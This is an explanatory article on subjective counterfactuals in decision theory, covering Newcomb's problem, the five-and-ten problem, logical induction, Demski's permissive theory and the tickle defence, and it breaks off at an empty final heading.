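# Subjective counterfactuals and Dutch-book coherence in decision theory

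## What is a counterfactual in decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. In the standard treatment, the agent assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome and takes the action from which it expects the most utility. To work out how much utility to expect, it has to judge what would happen if it took each action, including the ones it will turn down. In this setting, a counterfactual is a judgement about what would happen if the agent took a particular action, whether or not it does.

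Decision theorists mostly agree on how to calculate the expected value of an action, but they disagree about how to suppose that the agent takes it. For decades they asked which way of supposing is correct, and researchers who study artificial agents took up the same question. Between 2018 and 2021, Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Sam Eisenstat and others on the agent foundations forums (online forums for the mathematical theory of idealised agents) came to a different view, that counterfactuals are beliefs of the agent and need only cohere with its other beliefs and bets. Their arguments rely on a few older problems and tools.

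### Two ways of supposing

Nazi Germany tried to build nuclear weapons. There are two ways to suppose that it had them in 1944. We can treat the supposition as news about the actual world and add it to everything else we know, including that Hitler never used such weapons. We would then conclude that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Or we can treat it as a change to history and ask what would have followed had the project succeeded. Hitler would then probably have used the weapons. This example comes from the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The same two readings are available when an agent supposes that it takes a particular action.

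The *conditional expectation* of an action a, written edt(a) or E(U | Act = a), is the utility the agent expects given the information that it takes a. It is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's ordinary conditional probability given a, P(outcome and a) / P(a). Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by their conditional expectation.

The *counterfactual expectation*, cdt(a), is the utility the agent expects supposing it were to take a, by whatever notion of counterfactual it uses. The best-known notion is causal. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and write it E(U | do(Act = a)). The agent sets its action to a in its model of the world, recomputes everything causally downstream, and leaves everything else as it was. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by their physical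 effects in this way. In forum posts, "CDT" often means any rule that ranks actions by counterfactual expectations, which is less ambiguously called counterfactual decision theory.

In most everyday choices the two figures are equal. They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. We write p for the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, and count utility in dollars.

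| Action | Conditional expectation | Counterfactual expectation (causal) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | p × 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |

Conditioning on the agent's taking one box makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full, so an EDT agent takes one box. The conditional expectations favour this choice whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The do operation doesn't change the contents, because the predictor set them before the agent chose. The probability p that the box is full is therefore the same for both choices, and a CDT agent takes both boxes because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever p is.

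People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with a million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* replies that business class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. The chapter also argues that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she had seen, so the agent may as well take both without hearing her advice. The debate has gone on for more than fifty years without consensus.

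When the agent is almost sure which action it will take, the two columns differ mainly for the other action. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it will take both boxes. Then p is about 0.01, and the counterfactual expectation of taking both is about $11,000, the same as the conditional expectation. For the single box, the counterfactual expectation is about $10,000 and the conditional expectation is $990,000.

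A CDT agent can settle on a choice in Newcomb's problem, but it has trouble doing so in Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularised in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting there, because their appointment was always in Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be, survival is worth $1,000,000, and the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. An EDT agent stays in Damascus, because it dies either way and so expects $0 if it stays and −$1,000 if it flees.

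Now let q be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus. A causal supposition holds Death's whereabouts fixed, so

- cdt(stay) = (1 − q) × 1,000,000
- cdt(flee) = q × 1,000,000 − 1,000

An agent that is 90% sure it will stay is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100,000 to it and fleeing $899,000, so it resolves to flee. But then q drops to, say, 0.1, which makes staying worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000. As the agent comes to favour either action, it gains evidence that the other would be better. The two actions are equally valuable only at q = 0.5005, and the philosopher James Joyce has proposed that a rational deliberator settles there. At that point the agent is certain that it will die, yet it values each action at $499,500, as if it had an even chance of living. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), survival is worth 10 units and fleeing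 reduces the payoff by 1, so the actions are equally valuable at q = 0.55.

### A program that can read its own code

The difficulty that drew in researchers on artificial agents arises when an agent knows enough about itself, even without fanciful figures like Newcomb's predictor or Death. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, start with a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will take exactly one action. If it can read its own source code and reason well, it may be able to work out which one, and then every other action has probability zero. The conditional expectation of such an action is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by P(a) = 0.

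If an agent gives every action at least a small probability, the conditional expectation of each action is defined, but it can still be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its circuits and reverse its choice, and after such a strike it must pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1, and that it takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray reverses its choice. Then its conditional expectation for taking the $100 is about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so it takes the $1, which makes its belief about itself correct.

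The five-and-ten problem is a purer case because it involves no chance. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write both the agent and its universe as short programs, each with access to the other's code. The universe pays out whatever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5.

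The explanation relies on the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds a proof with x larger than y and takes the $5.
2. In that case P is true. Its first half holds because the universe pays $5 for the $5 bill. Its second half holds because the agent does not take the $10, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
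3. So a proof of P would guarantee the truth of P, and the agent's proof system is strong enough to establish this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation: if a system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, it can prove P. A proof of P therefore exists.
5. The agent finds such a proof and takes the $5.

No step in the proof contains a mistake. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent proves it and therefore doesn't take the $10. Logicians working on these agents call such a proof *spurious*. Further thought doesn't help the agent, because it has no false belief to discover.

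Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. They also consider an even-handed agent that looks for the shortest proofs first. This agent takes the $10 when the universe is this simple. But if the universe's code is rewritten so that its behaviour is harder to work out, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent takes the $5 again. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, attributes the problem to the agent knowing the order of its own search. The agent then knows that a proof of "the $10 yields $0" would turn up before a proof of any other value, which allows the spurious derivation to succeed.

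People don't have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may give an odd answer when asked what would happen if they took the $5 ("I'd have to be blind"), but they still take the $10. A formal agent can get stuck taking the $5 and holding an absurd belief about the $10 that it never has occasion to revise.

Such an agent seems to need a *logical counterfactual*, a supposition that a mathematical fact, such as a program's output, were different. Material implication gives a poor one, because a false supposition implies everything. Causal surgery on the agent's physical action handles the two bills better but ignores logical connections in other problems. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical deterministic programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other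 program cooperates with probability p, a causal reasoner expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. But the two programs must make the same choice, and each gets more if both cooperate. An agent that could correctly suppose "this program returns *cooperate*" would suppose the same of its twin.

This is why decision theorists have looked for a correct theory of counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if the mathematical function it computes had each of its possible outputs. They had to take the map of logical dependencies as given, and said that deriving it was perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

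That task is hard even to state. Soares and Fallenstein ask what supposing that a program cooperates should imply about an opponent that copies it 80% of the time, one that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that has only a rough model of its behavior. They also ask which laws of logic a program would break if it returned something it does not return, and what else would change. They were not certain that these questions had answers. Demski and Garrabrant later considered the idea that there are no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent. They replied that this alone does not resolve the mystery, because intelligent agents plainly do something when they decide. If counterfactuals are inventions, we still need a way to tell good ones from bad, and the obvious candidate is the standard that philosophers already apply to probabilities.

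### Coherence, bets and logical induction

An agent is coherent if its beliefs and bets are consistent with one another, whether or not the beliefs are true. The classical test is whether the agent would accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each seem acceptable to it when offered but together lose it money whatever happens.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. On the usual reading of probabilities as prices, it regards $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If it had given 0.4 to each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for $0.80 and collected $1, and the agent would again have lost $0.20. The agent can avoid both losses only if its two probabilities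 add up to 1.

The loss matters because it is a symptom of inconsistency. An agent can avoid the loss by declining to gamble, but it would still be willing to take each bet alone and unwilling to take them all together, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) identifies as the inconsistency. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti built on this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. De Finetti called beliefs open to a Dutch book incoherent and all others coherent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Coherence does not require accuracy, so an agent that gives 0.99 to rain in the Atacama desert and 0.01 to no rain is coherent. Demski's argument about counterfactuals extends the method to bets on the agent's own actions.

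De Finetti's standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker who knows a logical fact the agent has yet to work out, such as a distant digit of π, can sell the agent a bet that is certain to lose. Their remedy is *logical induction*, which the same researchers had set out at length in *Logical Induction* (2016). This method uses a market to assign probabilities to statements in a formal mathematical language, including claims about what a program will output. Each statement is a share worth $1 if true and nothing if false, and the reasoner's probability for it is the share price. The market counts as a logical inductor if no trader, meaning a computer program, that runs efficiently (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking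 only a limited sum. Prices must therefore converge, because if one swung forever between $0.40 and $0.60, a simple program could keep buying low and selling high. If distant digits of π are too hard to compute in time, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach $0.10 as n grows. These guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and *Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as impractical.

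### Exploration and the chicken rule

A logical inductor can still go wrong in the five-and-ten problem. In Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, each time taking the one with the higher conditional expectation at market prices. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5, which voids the bet because its condition wasn't met. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bet in the next round. The market's estimate for the $10 can stay wrong forever because the agent never takes that bill.

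The natural fix is *exploration*, taking actions that look worse in order to learn their effects. In the forced version, epsilon-exploration, the agent takes every action with some small probability ε, at moments it cannot predict. The trader's bet against the $10 is then occasionally settled at a loss, and the estimate recovers. One way to implement this is the *chicken rule*, under which the agent takes any action it is nearly sure it will not take. The rule began with agents that search for proofs, where "nearly sure" meant "able to prove". Vladimir Nesov suggested it, and Vladimir Slepnev built it into the agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. (UDT, updateless decision theory, picks the policy that looks best from the agent's prior, before accounting for its observations.) This agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes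 that action at once.

With the two bills, the agent can easily prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 yields $0, it could combine the two proofs to show that it does not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is sound, there is no proof that taking the $10 yields $0, and the agent never has to act on the rule. Benson-Tilsen was still uneasy about the rule, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete it from its code if it could.

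Two further problems arise when the agent really does explore. First, it learns the effect of doing something unpredictably, which may differ from the effect of doing it routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may miss a theft that only a random exploration step would trigger, so that theft could be profitable, while a settled habit of theft would lose the applicant the job. Second, some mistakes are irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal as an example of an action that no agent should try just to gather data, and recommends exploring only when the agent expects the information to be worth the risk. The post also describes a drawback of making exploration voluntary in this way. An agent that starts out convinced that any departure from its routine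 leads to hell will never depart from it, and so will never find out whether it was right.

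## What does it mean to call counterfactuals subjective?

Demski resisted this view before adopting it. Eisenstat had argued that a good agent ranks its actions by counterfactual expectations not computed from conditional probabilities. Demski objected that nobody knew which logical counterfactuals were correct. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) recalls gradually realising that Eisenstat did not think he needed to know which were correct. Eisenstat saw counterfactuals as simply a more general kind of belief than conditional probabilities, and thought an agent needed that generality to reason as people do.

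Demski explains the idea by analogy with probability. The few short axioms of probability came from treating degrees of belief as entirely up to the agent and asking only what makes a set of them consistent. Someone trying to invent those axioms would go astray by dwelling on the objectively correct degree of belief in rain, although that is a fair question, and Bayesians still argue about which beliefs an agent should start from. Demski proposes treating counterfactuals the same way, by assuming that a very wide range of them can be rational and then looking for the few constraints that rule some out.

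Ramsey had made this distinction for probability almost a century earlier. In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) measured a person's degrees of belief by the bets and other choices the person is willing to make. He separated a "lesser logic" of consistency from a "larger logic" of discovery, and placed the probability axioms in the lesser one. De Finetti used the word "coherent" to make the same distinction. Ramsey also tied belief closely to action. He called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer" (quoted in *The Next Swan*), and observed that a traveller unsure of the road shows how unsure he is by how far he will go to check it. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he dropped the psychology and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Counterfactual expectations fit this last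 version well, because an agent uses them only to rank its actions.

The analogy is weak because we can settle a bet on tomorrow's rain by observation, but nobody ever observes what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, so it is less obvious what could make a belief about it irrational. A subjective theory of counterfactuals therefore has to connect them to observation somewhere.

### The permissive theory

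Demski gives the name *permissive* to the version of the theory with the fewest constraints. It has four parts:

- The agent's language contains a basic counterfactual, C(A|B), which we can read as "if B were the case, A would be the case". It is primitive, meaning that it has no definition in terms of probability, causation or logical implication.
- C(A|B) and B together imply A.
- Any further axioms are weak enough that an agent can rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
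- The agent always takes the action that looks counterfactually best. It follows no chicken rule and never explores by force.

The last part avoids the irreversible mistakes that forced exploration would eventually cause. A permissive agent still experiments, but only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it.

The axiom in the second part connects counterfactuals to observation, because it implies that if B is true and A is false, then C(A|B) is false. Suppose an agent choosing between the $5 and the $10 believes that it would get nothing if it took the $10. If it takes the $10 and gets $10, it learns that the belief was false. The agent can run this test whenever it likes, because B is one of its own actions. If it takes the $5 instead, the axiom doesn't apply, and the agent can keep its belief about the $10, however silly.

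Newcomb's problem shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that the agent takes only the opaque box and finds the million.

| What the agent might have believed | After it takes one box and finds $1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| One box would yield $1,000,000 | Survives |
| One box would yield nothing | Refuted |
| Both boxes would yield $1,001,000 | Survives |
| Both boxes would yield $1,000 | Survives |

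A causal decision theorist holds that taking both boxes would have yielded $1,001,000, because the million was already there. Someone who trusts the predictor's record thinks the predictor would have foreseen that choice and left out the million, so taking both would have yielded $1,000. The axiom allows either belief. Demski came to think it too permissive, partly because it can stop an agent from learning what its actions do.

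The axiom is weaker than the idea behind it, which Demski states as the requirement that counterfactuals take the actual world to the actual world. If A and B are both true, the axiom rules out C(not-A|B) but does not imply C(A|B). That requires the further assumption that either C(A|B) or C(not-A|B) always holds. Demski is drawn to an assumption of this kind because it would let counterfactuals behave like ordinary probability distributions, but he is wary of adding much more. If counterfactuals had to respect all of logic, an agent that knew its own action would have nothing sensible to suppose about the alternatives.

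The axiom also deals with the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem because it works in only one direction. C(A|B) implies the material conditional "if B then A", but not the reverse. So even an agent with a proof of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" can still believe that it would get $10 if it took the $10, in which case it takes the $10. The Löbian argument then fails, because it needs the existence of the proof to guarantee that the agent takes the $5. This solution depends on keeping the axioms weak. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that if counterfactual reasoning follows rules of inference as rich as those of ordinary proof, someone can construct a similar problem within it. Demski agreed that the worry was serious.

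### The case for correct answers

Those who still hope for objective logical counterfactuals can point to two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It seems to be a fact about the programs that they make the same choice, whatever either of them believes. Jessica Taylor (2020) gives another motive in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, although she goes on to reject the idea. A robot learns that its source code is A, decides between X and Y, and takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. The robot remembers having had a real choice. To treat that choice as real, it must make sense of a world in which A outputs Y, even though such a world contradicts a mathematical fact.

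Ordinary language seems to support the objectivist too. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson compares the claim that if whales were fish their behaviour would be different with the claim that it would be just as it is. These sound like real alternatives, even though whales could not have been fish. But the standard theory, from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, makes both true. It says a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in all the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* explains that an impossible antecedent holds in no possible world, so the condition is met trivially. For a program that defects, "if this program cooperated, its twin would cooperate" and "if this program cooperated, its twin would defect" are then both true, so an agent can't use them to choose an action.

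An objectivist therefore needs a new theory. Demski, posting on the forum LessWrong as abramdemski, once tried to supply part of one by arguing that the correct logical counterfactuals are those that an agent would modify itself to have if it lacked them. Taylor doubts that any such project can succeed, because someone reasoning about a logically incoherent world can go only so far before running into a contradiction. This is a reason for pessimism but not a proof, since a theory might limit which inferences are allowed inside the supposition. But it is hard to see what would make one choice of allowed inferences the correct one. A subjectivist can accept the intuition about whales without answering that question, because a person can find one of the two claims more believable whether or not a fact settles the matter.

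### Supposing as learning

The theory Demski calls *inferential* needs no separate notion of counterfactual. To suppose an action, you temporarily add it to what you know and see what follows. Lewis considered a similar account in *Counterfactuals*. In a passage quoted in *The Method of Thought Experiments*, he has the reader imagine learning the antecedent for certain and reorganising their beliefs around it. The question of which beliefs to keep under a supposition then becomes the familiar one of how to revise beliefs given evidence.

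The inferential theory is very attractive because it handles suppositions with a method any agent already needs, the one it uses to take in information. A Bayesian conditions on the action, which gives evidential decision theory. An agent that searches for proofs adds the action as an axiom and looks for what it can then prove. This leaves no further question about where counterfactuals come from, or why they should have anything to do with experience.

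Demski nevertheless thinks that the theory is probably wrong. An agent that knows action a implies a bad result must infer that result when it supposes a. Suppose it has proved that taking the $10 leads to $0. A coherent agent then gives probability zero to "I take the $10 and get more than $0". If it gives taking the $10 any positive probability, its conditional probability of getting $0, given that it takes the $10, is 1. The agent therefore has to accept the conclusion of every such proof, including a spurious one that exists only because the agent acts on it. The chicken rule protects the agent in the simple five-and-ten problem, but Demski holds that almost any version of the inferential theory fails in harder cases of the same kind. His own *restrictive* theory keeps part of the idea, since counterfactual expectations would agree with conditional ones in practice, though the agent would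 not derive one from the other.

### No fact of the matter

Taylor's first alternative to logical counterfactuals is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened had an agent acted differently. There are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes. While the agent is deciding, it does not know what it will do, so several possibilities are open from its point of view. It can work out which consequences necessarily follow from each action, in the sense of the material conditional, and take the action with the best guaranteed consequences.

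This account explains why a deterministic program experiences a choice at all: it is uncertain of its own output until it finishes computing. The account doesn't require a world where the same code returns something else. But the conditionals are informative only while the action is unknown. An onlooker with more computing power already knows that the agent will take X, so for the onlooker every material conditional beginning "if the agent takes Y" is true, regardless of its consequent. Taylor regards this relativism as the main problem with nonrealism, because it leaves one agent unable to judge whether another has chosen well. The problem of spurious proofs also returns if an agent becomes sure of its action too early.

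Demski was surprised that Taylor treated this as one theory, since he finds two ideas in it. The first is that no outside fact dictates an agent's counterfactuals. The second, the inferential theory, is that an agent should evaluate an action by adding the action to what it knows and drawing conclusions. On the permissive theory, the first idea is true and the second is false, which avoids the trouble with proofs. Subjectivism about counterfactuals therefore doesn't imply evidential decision theory without a further argument, which for Demski is the Dutch book.

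The word "subjective" can obscure a second difference, which is that the permissive theory counts as realist by a test Demski proposes in the comments on Taylor's post. By this test, someone treats a counterfactual as real if it can be true or false independently of whether its condition is met. Suppose the counterfactual is "if it rains, Ann catches the bus", and the day turns out dry. The material conditional is then automatically true, and the conditional probability, by the usual definition, is undefined once rain has probability zero, so both count as nonrealist. C(Ann catches the bus | it rains) may still be either true or false, which makes the permissive theory realist. Demski told Taylor that an agent is no longer nonrealist if it believes in basic counterfactual facts with little to constrain them beyond its own beliefs. On the permissive theory, an agent has real opinions about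 what would happen, and they are subjective because hardly any such opinion is irrational.

Taylor by then preferred her second alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code and so would never have seen that its code was A. This requires no impossible world, but it does require supposing that the programmers wrote different code in the past. Demski objected that such worlds may be too strange to guide a choice. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10. To evaluate going right, it must picture a version of itself that goes right despite all that experience. The most likely worlds containing such an agent might be ones where going right yields 100, which would be a terrible reason to go right. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine that code which reliably maximises a quantity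 would go right when left is plainly better. Each found a real problem with the other's approach. The permissive theory avoids this dispute because it does not require the imagined world to be consistent.

### Can we judge counterfactuals from outside?

Coherence allows many different counterfactuals, and Chris Leong argues in *The Nature of Counterfactuals* that we can't choose among them by asking which serve an agent best without already using counterfactuals. He asks why agents don't believe, for instance, that the world will explode if they publish a forum post. Presumably such agents would do badly, but judging this means comparing how various agents would fare in various possible worlds, which requires a view about which worlds are possible. An agent that considers a certain set of worlds will conclude that agents who consider the same set choose best, so it ends up endorsing the set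 it started with. Leong infers that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. He compares this with Kant's claim that the mind imposes some basic concepts on experience, except that Leong lets evidence revise the starting point.

In January 2022 he offered a prize for the best response. His announcement, *$1000 USD prize*, raises the objection that we may need counterfactuals only to justify counterfactuals, not to understand what they are. He answers that a person could manipulate the right symbols without having the concept, but could not describe the procedure without an "if". This answer seems weak, since the "if" in an instruction such as "given this string, do that" is an ordinary conditional, and the argument about justification is stronger.

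The winning entry, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022) by the forum member tailcalled, tries to reduce the circularity by arguing that causation is real even if counterfactuals are our invention. Many organisms with slightly different DNA evolve in the same world, and those that reason causally tend to leave more descendants. This explains why humans think in counterfactuals by describing only what did happen, not what would have happened. Tailcalled admits that some circularity may return when we prefer the causal reading of this evolutionary account. Explaining where a habit of thought came from also doesn't settle whether we should extend it to Newcomb's problem, where causal reasoning is itself in dispute.

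Subjective probability is circular in a similar way. An agent that uses its own expectations to evaluate rival sets of starting beliefs will normally favour its own starting beliefs. Bayesians have accepted this, and a subjectivist about counterfactuals can too. Leong's argument is a stronger objection to identifying the correct counterfactuals by their performance than it is to subjectivism. It has not so far produced constraints of its own, and Leong wrote in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022) that he had not known how to apply the insight.

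### Credences in counterfactuals

Philosophers of language had been assigning degrees of belief to counterfactuals long before the forum debate. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, argues that these degrees of belief are conditional probabilities and that counterfactuals have no truth conditions. Suppose a doctor is about 90% sure that Fred will be cured if he has an operation, but Fred declines it. With no new information, the doctor now thinks it 90% likely that he would have been cured. On Lewis's theory, the doctor ought to be certain that this counterfactual is false, because there are close possible worlds in which the operation goes wrong. Edgington considers this a serious fault in the theory.

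The relevant conditional probability is usually the one from before the matter was settled, with some later facts added. In another of her examples, a driver whose car breaks down misses a flight and remarks that he would otherwise be halfway to Paris. The mechanic, who has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, tells him he would be dead. A crash was very unlikely beforehand, but it did not depend on whether he was aboard, so we hold it fixed. Demski similarly treats everyday counterfactuals as conditional probabilities, taken from a past state of belief or from the viewpoint of a reasonable third party. He distinguishes these from the counterfactuals an agent uses to make decisions, which serve a different purpose and may need different rules.

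Edgington's claim that the conditional probability is not the probability of any proposition matters for C(A|B), which is a proposition. Stalnaker had once hoped to find a conditional "if B then A" whose probability always equals P(A|B). In the comments to his 2021 post, Demski gives a short derivation, related to results of Lewis's, that shows why this fails. Let X be the supposed conditional. Its probability is an average over whether A is true:

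P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

Now apply Stalnaker's equation to the agent's beliefs after it learns A. Its probability for X must then equal the probability of A given both B and A, which is 1. After it learns not-A, its probability for X must equal the probability of A given B and not-A, which is 0. Substituting these values gives

P(X) = 1 × P(A) + 0 × P(not-A) = P(A)

But P(X) was supposed to equal P(A|B). So P(A|B) = P(A), and no proposition can be evidence for or against another. This is clearly false for a fair die. If A is "the roll is a six" and B is "the roll is even", then P(A|B) is 1/3, but the derivation makes it 1/6.

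The argument assumes that B is compatible with both A and not-A, and that the equation still holds after the agent conditions on new information. Some philosophers have tried to avoid the result by rejecting the second assumption, but Demski finds it pretty damning. Edgington's intuitive explanation is that a conditional probability is restricted to the cases where B holds, just as "Most of the red balls have a spot" is a claim about the red balls alone. No property X always makes that claim equivalent to "Most balls in the bag are X."

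The derivation does not refute the permissive theory, because that theory does not equate the probability of C(A|B) with P(A|B). If C(A|B) is a proposition, anyone who wants counterfactuals to match conditional expectations cannot require the two to be equal for every pair of propositions and through every update. They can require only a looser match, such as agreement for the actions available to the agent at the time of choice.

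Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, identifies a condition under which they do match. He imagines an expert who reasons perfectly and knows everything anyone could know at the time, and proposes that our credence in a counterfactual should equal our expectation of the expert's conditional credence. His main example is Jim, a canny investor considering ostrich futures that most people would expect to lose money. Jim's investing would be evidence that the market is better than it looks, so we expect that if he does invest, he will profit. Yet we also think that if he were to invest, he would lose. The expert already knows the state of the market and learns nothing about it from Jim's decision, so for her the two judgements coincide.

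Bradley's rule gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem. An expert who knows what is in the opaque box gives probability 1 to getting $1,001,000 from taking both boxes if the box is full, and probability 0 if it is empty. An agent who is unsure of the contents, and gives probability p to the box being full, should therefore also give probability p to the claim that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. Bradley's theory requires this credence, while the permissive theory only allows it.

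His proof that the expert's two judgements coincide applies to any agent. Suppose that conditioning on B does not change an agent's probability for C(A|B), so that P(C(A|B)) = P(C(A|B) | B). Suppose also that, when B is true, C(A|B) is true exactly when A is. This combines the permissive axiom with the addition that Demski was drawn to. Then P(C(A|B) | B) = P(A|B), so P(C(A|B)) = P(A|B).

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem violates the first supposition. If the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent gives probability 0.5 to the opaque box being full. By causal reasoning, it therefore gives probability 0.5 to the claim that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. Conditional on the agent taking both boxes, the probability of that claim falls to 0.01. The gap between the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations arises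 entirely because its action is evidence about its own counterfactuals.

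## Does self-knowledge make causal and evidential expectations agree?

An agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ when the agent would learn something from its own action. If the agent knows itself well enough, the two might therefore agree. Defenders of evidential decision theory were using this idea by the early 1980s. Demski took it up in mid-2017, when he re-examined his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality. This began the work collected in his forum series *CDT=EDT?*.

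### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In the thought experiment *Smoking Lesion*, a genetic lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than others, even though smoking does not cause it. Should an agent smoke if it would enjoy smoking whether or not it has cancer?

Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100. Half of all people have the lesion. All of them get cancer, and nobody else does. The lesion is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers.

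| Action | Conditional expectation | Counterfactual expectation (causal) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.8 × (−100) + 10 = −70 | 0.5 × (−100) + 10 = −40 |
| Abstain | 0.2 × (−100) = −20 | 0.5 × (−100) = −50 |

EDT recommends abstaining, although abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. This looks like a plain mistake, and unlike in Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT's advice can't defend it by citing better results.

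The philosopher Ellery Eells answered with what became known as the tickle defence. The lesion can influence a deliberate choice only through something in the agent's mind, such as a craving (the "tickle"). Suppose people have so far smoked exactly when they felt the craving. An agent that notices the craving is then 80% sure that it has the lesion, and it stays 80% sure whether or not it smokes. Its conditional expectations are −70 for smoking and −80 for abstaining, so EDT now recommends smoking. The agent doesn't need to know whether it has the lesion, only whether it has the craving through which the lesion influences its choice.

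Not every inclination comes with a feeling, so Eells also gave a version that relies on deliberation. As *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) explains it, a fully rational agent calculates its expectations, leans towards one action, and then recalculates with that leaning as part of its evidence. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the evidential theory, proposed a related test called *ratifiability*. A decision is ratifiable if the action still looks best assuming the agent has decided on it.

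Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem tracks the agent's decision, and the agent has a small chance of deciding one thing and doing the other. Once the agent has decided on one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. The decision to take one box is therefore not ratifiable. Once the agent has decided on both boxes, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, but taking both is still worth more, at $11,000 compared with $10,000 for one, so this decision is ratifiable. An EDT agent that accepts only ratifiable decisions therefore takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

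In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) describes both defences as ways of conditioning on whatever carries the misleading correlation, so that EDT imitates causal reasoning. He argues that the imitation fails in some ordinary cases, where the best act is one that won't influence the outcome the agent wants. But his objection is mainly to how agents arrive at their probabilities, while the defences concern what follows from those probabilities.

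### Robots that cannot introspect

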